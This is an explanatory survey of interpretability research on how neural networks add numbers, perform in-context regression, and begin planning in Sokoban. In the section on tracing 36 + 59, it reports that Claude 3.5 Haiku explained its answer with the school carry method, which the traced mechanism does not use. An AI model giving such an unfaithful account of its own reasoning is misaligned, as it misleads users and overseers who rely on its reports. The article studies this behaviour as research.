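Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

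cos(A + B) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(A + B) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores for all seven candidates, using two frequencies, are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
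| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the second increases the gap between it and the other answers. The extra frequencies matter much more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113 with k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so very slight noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

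### Evidence from the mod-113 network

The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually added nearly all the others correctly, which a table of the training pairs could not have done.

Nanda and colleagues first applied Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that turn each number into activations. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six stood out, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that lead from the MLP to the output consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' size.

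Those output weights define ten directions in the MLP's activations. Along these directions, Nanda and colleagues found the predicted cosines and sines of the summed angle, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, but these directions came from the network's own weights, so the network must use the information along them. The scoring formula in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

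In ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. The original error was tiny, so the improvement matters less than the fact that the removal did no harm. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

The second step has the weakest support. The cosines and sines of the summed angle are clearly present after the MLP, but Nanda and colleagues could only approximately explain how attention and the MLP produce them. The outputs of 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula made of products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. That formula describes the outputs but leaves some doubt about how the units compute them.

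### The jump from memorising to generalising

The network did not use this method from the start. It quickly got every training pair right but failed on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

To find out what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error throughout training, both with only the five key frequencies left in the output and with only those frequencies removed. They made the second measurement on the training pairs, because a network that had memorised them should hardly need the key frequencies.

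This was the case for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more damage while accuracy on new pairs was still poor, so the circular method was developing before it showed in the network's behaviour. Accuracy on new pairs jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circular one needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never made this change. With enough training data, the errors on training pairs and new pairs fell together.

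Barez and colleagues describe a later version of this explanation, by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, but the general method needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. This explanation implies that a network could lose its general method if training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this prediction. The size of the initial weights can also cause or prevent the delay. The amount of data and the size of the initial weights also determined whether van Rossem and Saxe's odd-ones networks remained tables.

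The two error measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could use them to explain a jump afterwards, but had no way to predict when one would occur.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and reported that similar networks use a different one. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed so that both input numbers always counted equally.

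The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies activations by attention weights that depend on the input. Fixed attention can only add the two points. The MLP then has to do the remaining computation on their sum with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. For addition modulo 7 with k = 1, the pairs whose sum is 2 have these midpoints:

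| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. Doubling the angle of either direction along this line gives 102.9°, the angle for 2. The network therefore only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding which slice of a pizza the point is in. This requires absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute exactly.

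The method has a weakness when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other. Their midpoint is then so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Zhong and colleagues' formula for the score reflects this:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. For 3 + 6, the first factor reduces the score to 0.22 of its full value when k = 1, but only to 0.90 when k = 2. A higher score on one circle can therefore make up for a low score on another.

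The fixed-attention network fits this description well. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores on each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91 per cent. The network with ordinary attention still had perfect accuracy with three circles, and when it did fail, its failures did not depend on the difference between a and b.

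Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the learned method changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, this change required more flexible attention. The task was the same throughout, so the method depended on details of the network's design.

A less noticed result in the same paper is more of a problem for both methods. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. Others reached perfect accuracy with numbers arranged along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain how those networks add.

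### A contested account of permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tried to extend the Clock to other operations. A matrix, which is a grid of numbers, can represent a rotation, and multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. Matrices can represent many other operations too. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn such matrices, multiply them and use the result to calculate a score for each candidate answer. This score has the same role as the cosine in the Clock.

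Their main test used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They reported several kinds of evidence, mostly modelled on Nanda and colleagues' analysis.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed networks trained on the same task and found a different method. Their networks sort the rearrangements into cosets, which are sets that share some property, such as moving the first object to the fourth place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to the second place, and the next moves whatever is in the second place to the fourth, the combined rearrangement must move the first object to the fourth place. That rules out four-fifths of the 120 candidates, and a few more facts of this kind rule out all but one.

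So two groups studied the same task with similar networks and described different algorithms, and each had detailed evidence.

### Attempts to unify the accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset method are versions of one strategy. The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

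The theorem does not apply directly to 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use an approximate version instead. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the only candidate in every group. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 is in both groups.

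This description is so general that it risks fitting almost anything, but it does predict that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so that doubling the modulus adds a roughly constant number. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in simple feedforward networks and both of Zhong's types of transformer, for prime and non-prime moduli. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the Clock to modular multiplication, accepts that the work of McCracken and colleagues unifies the known addition methods.

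In a second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the first layer of MLP units, including those in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. For each frequency, these inputs formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts, and the units responded most strongly when a and b were equal. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

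The two kinds of network still differ in their outputs, which Zhong and colleagues found to depend on the difference between a and b to very different degrees. A shared first step does not by itself explain why.

All sides agree that many networks carry out the first and third of the three steps that Nanda and colleagues proposed, placing numbers on circles and scoring candidates with cosines. They disagree about the second step, how the network gets from two angles to their sum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains part of this step for two-layer networks by calculating how units that each follow one frequency combine to carry out the whole method.

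*Assign and Add* (2026) gives more direct evidence about which components do the adding. It studied a two-layer transformer that adds modulo a fixed number and can also handle variables, such as finding x + 3 given that x is 5. In this model, attention fetches the two numbers and the MLP adds them. When the researchers isolated the path that carries the numbers through the second layer's attention and MLP to the output, that path alone added correctly 99.94 per cent of the time.

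### Heuristics in language models

A language model has to do ordinary addition, in which totals don't wrap around to 0. Sums are also a tiny part of the text it learns from, so its addition circuits have to share the network with everything else it learns.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, reports that language models add using a "bag of heuristics". The paper found that each important MLP neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with certain digits, and raises the scores of answers that fit. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by pattern and argued that their combined effects explain most of the model's accuracy.

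One neuron in layer 30 shows how narrow and untidy these rules are. Nikankin and colleagues classified it under two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. The number tokens it promotes most strongly include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948, 891 and 349. The neuron is useful only in combination with others, which have to outweigh the wrong tokens it promotes.

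A simplified example shows how such votes can still give an exact answer. Suppose one rule for 36 + 59 gives a point to every number from 88 to 97, and another gives a point to every number that ends in 5. Each rule gives points to many wrong answers, but only 95 gets a point from both.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, describes something much closer to the Clock. They found that language models represent a number by a quantity that grows steadily with it and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forwards traces a helix, like the thread of a screw.

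On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position for numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°. The sum is at 342°, the position for 95, but a small error would make it look like 94 or 96. This circle therefore gives the approximate total, and the period-10 circle gives its last digit.

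In the model whose layers the paper describes in detail, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer. The helix has only nine parameters, but at some layers it fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Interventions also indicated that the helix affects the model's answer.

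Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as compelling evidence that all three models they tested use the Clock. It is good evidence that the models represent the answer as a helix and use it, but weaker evidence of how they compute that helix from the helices for a and b, which is the step in dispute for the small transformers. The Pizza would also produce a point for a + b on each circle. A set of heuristic neurons could too, if each contributed a small part of the helix, so the two papers' findings may be compatible.

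### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, that traced a single sum through its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an extra network to break the model's activations down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and then estimated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the final answer. To work out what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

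For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. The first works with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a total near 92. The second works with last digits. Features for a number that ends in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which leads to one for a total that ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

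The method has no separate step for carrying the 1. The first path estimates the whole total, not just the tens, so its estimate already includes the carry. That estimate can be off by a few units, because the last digit corrects it.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Neither path works like that, so the model's account is not evidence of how it adds. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

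The features also work outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

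The tracing method leaves out the computations that determine which tokens the model attends to, as a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges. The graph for 36 + 59 therefore does not explain how the model selects the two numbers and brings them together.

The two paths fit the helix well, since its period-10 circle encodes the last digit and its other parts encode the approximate size. They also resemble McCracken and colleagues' approximate remainder method, in which each component narrows the possible answers and only their overlap gives the exact one. Those studies did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

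*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B also reuses its addition circuits across subjects. It uses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model would add 8 and 6 in the usual way and then have to turn 14 into February. It does not use a separate mechanism for a cycle of 12. The paper calls this a truly general algorithm and treats it as a reason to trust the model on new examples. The reuse is good evidence against a separate lookup table for each subject. But sums about months and hours are small, so it does not establish that the mechanism works for large numbers.

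### Whether a combination of heuristics is an algorithm

For two-digit numbers, the method that the Anthropic researchers traced can reasonably be called an algorithm. It computes an approximate total and a last digit, then combines them into an answer. Changing one of these intermediate results changes the answer as expected. The lookup step does not disqualify it, because column addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Column addition works for numbers of any length because it reuses the same small table for every column.

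A bag of heuristics with no such repetition is closer to a table. If each rule covers a certain range of results, the model needs new rules for every new range, so accuracy on longer numbers is a useful test.

The two-path method would have trouble with longer numbers. Its last-digit path would work unchanged on 4,836 + 2,759, because it uses only the last digits. The size path would have to estimate the total, 7,595, to within about five units, which allows a much smaller relative error than estimating 95 to within five. Each additional digit cuts the allowed relative error by a factor of ten. The model could instead split numbers into blocks of digits and add each block separately, but then it would have to pass carries between blocks. A carry can change every digit, as in 999,999 + 1, so a model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out the carries before it writes the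 first digit.

Early results fit this expectation. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it reported that the model correctly answered nearly all two-digit sums, about 80 per cent of three-digit sums, 25 per cent of four-digit sums and 9 per cent of five-digit sums. If GPT-3 had added column by column, with the same chance of a mistake in each column, 80 per cent accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 74 per cent on four-digit sums and 69 per cent on five-digit sums. The actual decline was much steeper. This evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-3 received long numbers split into irregular pieces, which could have made any method harder to apply.

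Those figures may not hold for current models, which have had far more training. Current models are also harder to test, because they can run a program or write out the sum column by column, and each written step gives them extra computation. A correct answer to a twenty-digit sum is evidence about the network's own method of adding only if the model had to answer immediately and without tools.

The small transformer would also fail a test on longer numbers, since it has no token for any number above 112. But addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 sums, and the network learned a method that works for nearly all of them after training on fewer than a third. Ordinary addition has no largest sum, so the method traced for 36 + 59 is better described as an algorithm for adding small numbers than for addition in general.

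## Regression carried out inside a transformer's forward pass

The networks that add numbers apply the same rule to every input, so training can build that rule into the weights. For in-context regression, the rule changes with every input, so a transformer has to infer it from examples during a forward pass.

### The task

Suppose the input contains two examples and a question:

x = (1, 0), y = 2

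x = (0, 1), y = −1

x = (1, 1), y = ?

Every y comes from a linear rule, y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here w is (2, −1), so the answer is 1. Researchers draw a new w at random for each input, so the network practically never gets the same rule twice and cannot answer from a stored list of rules. Since the network's weights are frozen, it has to hold whatever it infers about w in its activations, as RAPTOR did with the thrust-to-weight ratio.

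This kind of improvement, from examples in the input, is called in-context learning. Linear regression is a convenient test case because statisticians have several procedures for it and know when those procedures give different answers.

### One gradient step as attention

One procedure is gradient descent on w, using the squared error over the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, this is just −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives

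w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a further input is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

An attention layer computes a similar weighted sum. Each position has a key and a value, and the position that collects information has a query. The layer takes the dot product of the query with every key and uses the results to weight the values. Standard attention first passes the dot products through a softmax function, which makes them positive and add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its output is Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query). If the key is xᵢ, the query is x_query and the value is ηyᵢ, this is the gradient-descent prediction.

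With η = 1, the gradient step on the two examples gives w = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1), which predicts 1 for (1, 1). The attention layer computes the same prediction without calculating w. The query's dot product with each example is 1, so the layer adds 2 × 1 and −1 × 1 to get 1.

The formula can also be described as kernel smoothing, which adds up the known answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) accept that both descriptions fit a single layer, but they prefer gradient descent because it also explains what several layers can do. Each layer subtracts from every yᵢ the part that the current w already accounts for, and the next layer works on what remains.

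More than one step is usually necessary. One step gave the exact answer in the example only because the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles. If the examples are instead (1, 0) with answer 2 and (1, 1) with answer 1, the rule is still (2, −1), and the right answer for (0, 1) is −1. With η = 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 after one step and −0.55 after six.

### Trained weights and the construction

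The identity shows that attention can take a gradient step. To test whether training leads to this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples each. Each token held a ten-component input x and its y. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand from the formula, choosing its step size to minimize error on 10,000 tasks, not to match the trained layer.

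On new tasks the two layers had the same error, and the linear rules implied by their predictions were almost identical. When the inputs or the rule were larger than in training, both layers got worse to the same extent. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled down each layer's updates and applied the layer 50 times in a row, the errors also fell together.

They then compared the weights themselves by averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after a simple correction for scale. The resulting layer performed as well as either. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because it shows that training arrived at essentially the same weights.

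However, a single linear layer can do little else. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best possible solution is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales some directions before taking the step. Successful training should therefore find something similar.

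With more layers, the trained networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

xᵢ → xᵢ − γ Σ (xⱼ · xᵢ) xⱼ

This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, which makes gradient descent converge faster. Matching a network with five different layers required tuning a step size and a γ for every layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights in the same simple way increased the error, so the evidence for these deeper networks is mainly about behaviour.

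Standard attention, which uses softmax, matches gradient descent less closely. For the query (1, −1), the example at (0, 1) should have a weight of −1, but softmax produces only positive weights. One softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two came much closer because one head's output can be subtracted from the other's. When an attention score a is small, e^a is about 1 + a, and the subtraction removes the unwanted 1. The trained heads' weights showed this cancellation, though their error was still higher than that of gradient descent. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales activations in most transformers, also weakened the match.

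### Transformers trained to predict sequences

Language models don't train on regression problems. They learn to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the training is closer to this. The transformers receive a sequence of vectors and predict the next one, where

next vector = W × current vector + noise

and W is a new random matrix for every sequence. Each pair of neighbouring vectors is then a regression example. In a one-number version, the sequence 8, 4, 2 contains the examples 8 → 4 and 4 → 2, which imply a factor of 0.5 and a next number of 1.

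A linear layer that received the pairs ready-made again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the researchers replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with only 16 and lost almost no accuracy. The reduced network was still hard to interpret, so they used probes and found that later layers contained increasingly accurate estimates of the next vector. They also found a version of the current vector corrected for how the earlier vectors vary and overlap, an intermediate result their theory predicts.

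The researchers also trained standard transformers, with softmax, MLPs and one vector per token. The first layer learned to attend to the current and previous positions, which combines the two halves of each regression example. As sequences got longer, the error of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively. As before, the researchers had set the algorithm's parameters to make it accurate, not to match the networks.

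The network could instead look for an earlier vector similar to the current one and predict whatever followed it. Induction heads, a well-known circuit in language models, work this way. Close matches become rare as vectors get longer, so this method's error grows, while regression's error hardly changes. Matching also depends on softmax to pick out the best match. The researchers replaced the softmax layers one at a time with linear layers trained to copy their outputs. For long enough vectors, this made little difference except in the first layer, and that is evidence against matching as the main method.

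Their explanation also predicts a particular mistake. If one of these networks receives a regression problem in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, it should treat y₁ → x₂ as an example too, because it learned to pair all neighbours. The networks learned from such problems without retraining, but less well than ordinary regression, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Ordinary least squares applied to all the neighbouring pairs behaved the same way. This shared mistake is more convincing evidence for the mechanism than another accurate prediction would be, since many methods would be accurate.

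For the deeper networks, the remaining evidence is error curves and probes. A causal intervention on an intermediate estimate would be a stronger test. The researchers also say that their sequences are far from language, which has discrete tokens and a deep hierarchical structure. They call the result a "mesa-optimizer", a learned optimiser inside the network. But a commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* points out that the original definition requires an internal search.

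### Ridge regression

Least squares chooses the w with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, which pulls w towards zero and makes the prediction less sensitive to noise in the examples. If the entries of w and the noise both come from normal distributions centred on zero, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the entries. Zhao notes that ridge regression then gives the posterior mean, which is the average over all possible rules, each weighted by its probability given the examples.

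The choice of examples determines whether an experiment can distinguish these methods. The table gives each method's prediction for (0, 1) from each of two sets of examples that fit the rule (2, −1).

| Method | (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 | (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Least squares | −1 | −1 |

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared a 16-layer transformer's predictions with those of several regression methods. Without noise, the transformer's predictions closely matched least squares and differed clearly from those of one gradient step or an average of the nearest examples. When they added noise, its predictions best matched ridge regression with the theoretically optimal regularization strength λ at every noise level they tried.

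The best-matching algorithm also depended on the network's size. One step of gradient descent was the nearest match for a single-layer network, though not a close one. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to read two intermediate quantities. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares w around layer 12, which is the order in which a regression procedure would compute them. The best probes were small networks that could have done some of the computation themselves, but probes did worse on a control network that had learned a single fixed rule.

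These results conflict with gradient descent less than they might seem to, because ridge regression specifies an answer and gradient descent is one way to compute it. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives weights that let a transformer approximate ridge regression to any desired accuracy, and *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) describes that construction as based on gradient descent. To identify the method a transformer uses, researchers have to look at how its prediction changes from layer to layer.

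### Newton's method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers perform linear regression using a version of Newton's method that repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse. They concluded that the transformers do not use gradient descent.

Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by its inverse, 1/4. Newton's method finds 1/4 by starting with a guess m and repeatedly replacing it with 2m − 4m². Starting from 0.1, the guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. In regression, the 4 is replaced by a matrix that records how much the inputs vary and overlap, and least squares needs the inverse of that matrix. The table compares the error remaining under Newton's method with that of gradient descent from the same start.

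| Further steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| Newton's method | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

Gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, while Newton's method squares it. Each Newton step therefore doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error. The difference is greatest for ill-conditioned problems, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variance is 100 times larger in the most variable direction than in the least, gradient descent with the best fixed step size needs about 230 steps to reduce the slowest-shrinking error a hundredfold, while Newton's method needs eight from the same start.

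Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on regression problems and fitted a new output layer to each internal layer to read a prediction at every depth. The predictions improved much faster from layer to layer than they would under gradient descent. Each middle layer matched about three steps of Newton's method, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Ill-conditioned inputs hardly slowed the transformers down. These results are strong evidence that these networks don't perform one ordinary gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence that they use Newton's method, because other fast procedures could produce similar predictions.

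The two accounts have also become more similar. In von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 construction, the layers gradually approximate the same kind of inverse before a final gradient step. Fu and colleagues mention later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge as fast as Newton's method. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the inverse each layer computes.

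### Selection among known tasks

A transformer might use the examples to recognise a task it learned in training, rather than to work out a rule. Suppose a network has trained only on the rules (2, −1) and (0, 3). One example is often enough to tell them apart, and the network can then apply the stored rule. If the examples instead follow the rule (5, 5), regression predicts 10 for (1, 1), but a network that can only choose between its two rules predicts 1 or 3.

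New rules are therefore a good test. The networks in the regression experiments pass it, since every rule they receive is new. But they also trained on an unlimited supply of rules, and *Learning without training* (2025) cites evidence that the ability to learn new tasks in context depends on how diverse the training data are.

To test whether a language model performs regression, researchers can give it examples with wrong answers. Regression depends on the answers, so swapping the 2 and the −1 in the opening example changes the rule to (−1, 2). A model that only has to recognise the task may not need correct answers. *Learning without training* describes experiments in which replacing the examples' answers with random labels reduced language models' accuracy only slightly. On those tasks, the models must have relied largely on what they had learned in training.

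### The dispute over pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from transformers trained specifically to learn from examples. Some weights can carry out gradient descent, but this doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces them.

Researchers tested LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on four text classification tasks. They either put examples in the prompt or used gradient descent to fine-tune the model's weights on the same examples, leaving them out of the prompt. The two methods gave different accuracies and made different words more likely. When the task was sorting news articles by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69 per cent, roughly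 the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt.

This shows that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism that von Oswald and colleagues proposed, in which gradient descent improves a small linear model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this mechanism by fine-tuning part of one layer, but they acknowledge they could not test every part. The low overlap in promoted words is also hard to interpret, because versions of the model fine-tuned with different training settings mostly had low overlap with one another.

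Their argument about the order of examples is better. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt changed LLaMA's predictions considerably. Tokens in a language model cannot attend to later tokens, so even a stack of layers built to take gradient steps could depend on order, because each example would be corrected using only the ones before it. However, LLaMA was also much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time.

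Shen and colleagues also point out that the key and query matrices in the construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros in a model of LLaMA's size, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is less persuasive, because the same computation needs matrices with few zeros if the model spreads each x over many units.

Some evidence supports the other side. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues, who concluded that in-context learning in language models resembles fine-tuning. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to predict the outputs of "machines" that turn an input x into an output y. Each machine followed its own linear rule with a little noise. GPT-3's predictions improved with each example and were at least as good as those of a standard Bayesian regression, although the prompt did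 not say that the rules were linear.

The Bayesian method was a weak comparison in one respect, because it started from the assumption that the intercept was near 0 when it was actually near −100. GPT-3 also started with a poor assumption, that y would be positive and increase with x, but after two machines it expected y to be negative and decrease with x. It could not have made this change without using the answers. The experiment is good evidence that a pretrained model can infer an unfamiliar numerical rule, but it does not identify the procedure the model used, because the researchers had access only to the model's outputs.

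### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the theory beyond linear attention. It proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity. That would make softmax's absence from the earlier theory a smaller problem for the gradient-descent account, but it would not show that language models trained on text learn this way. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* questions whether ordinary attention is suitable for in-context learning in general tasks. *Learning without training* still describes implicit gradient descent as a hypothesis, and notes that research on standard transformers has mostly used prompts of input-output pairs.

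Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model trained to predict text has to adapt to its context, because earlier tokens carry information about which kind of source produced the sequence. In their theory, how well a model learns any task in context depends on the whole set of tasks in its training data. They tested this on synthetic data.

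Selection and regression could then be the same kind of inference under different training conditions. A network trained on two rules only has to decide between them, while one trained on normally distributed rules has to calculate something like ridge regression. Zhao's 2026 account similarly treats in-context learning as an algorithm shaped by the distribution of training tasks. A language model's training data contain both familiar tasks and unfamiliar numerical patterns, so we have no strong reason to expect the model to use one procedure for all of them.

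## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

A transformer that does regression can calculate its answer directly from the examples, but in a puzzle such as Sokoban, a player often has to consider moves that turn out to be wrong. Researchers have examined in unusual detail how one small recurrent network plays Sokoban, down to the weights that extend its plans.

### The game

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor squares. The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the next square is free. The player cannot pull boxes.

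This makes some mistakes permanent. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. If a box sits in a corner, with walls above it and to its right, the player cannot reach the squares from which to push it down or left, so the box can never be moved. A box against a long wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. If there is no target along that wall, the level may become unsolvable while the player can still make dozens of other moves. Pushing a box onto its target too early can also make the level unsolvable, because the box can block the way for the next one.

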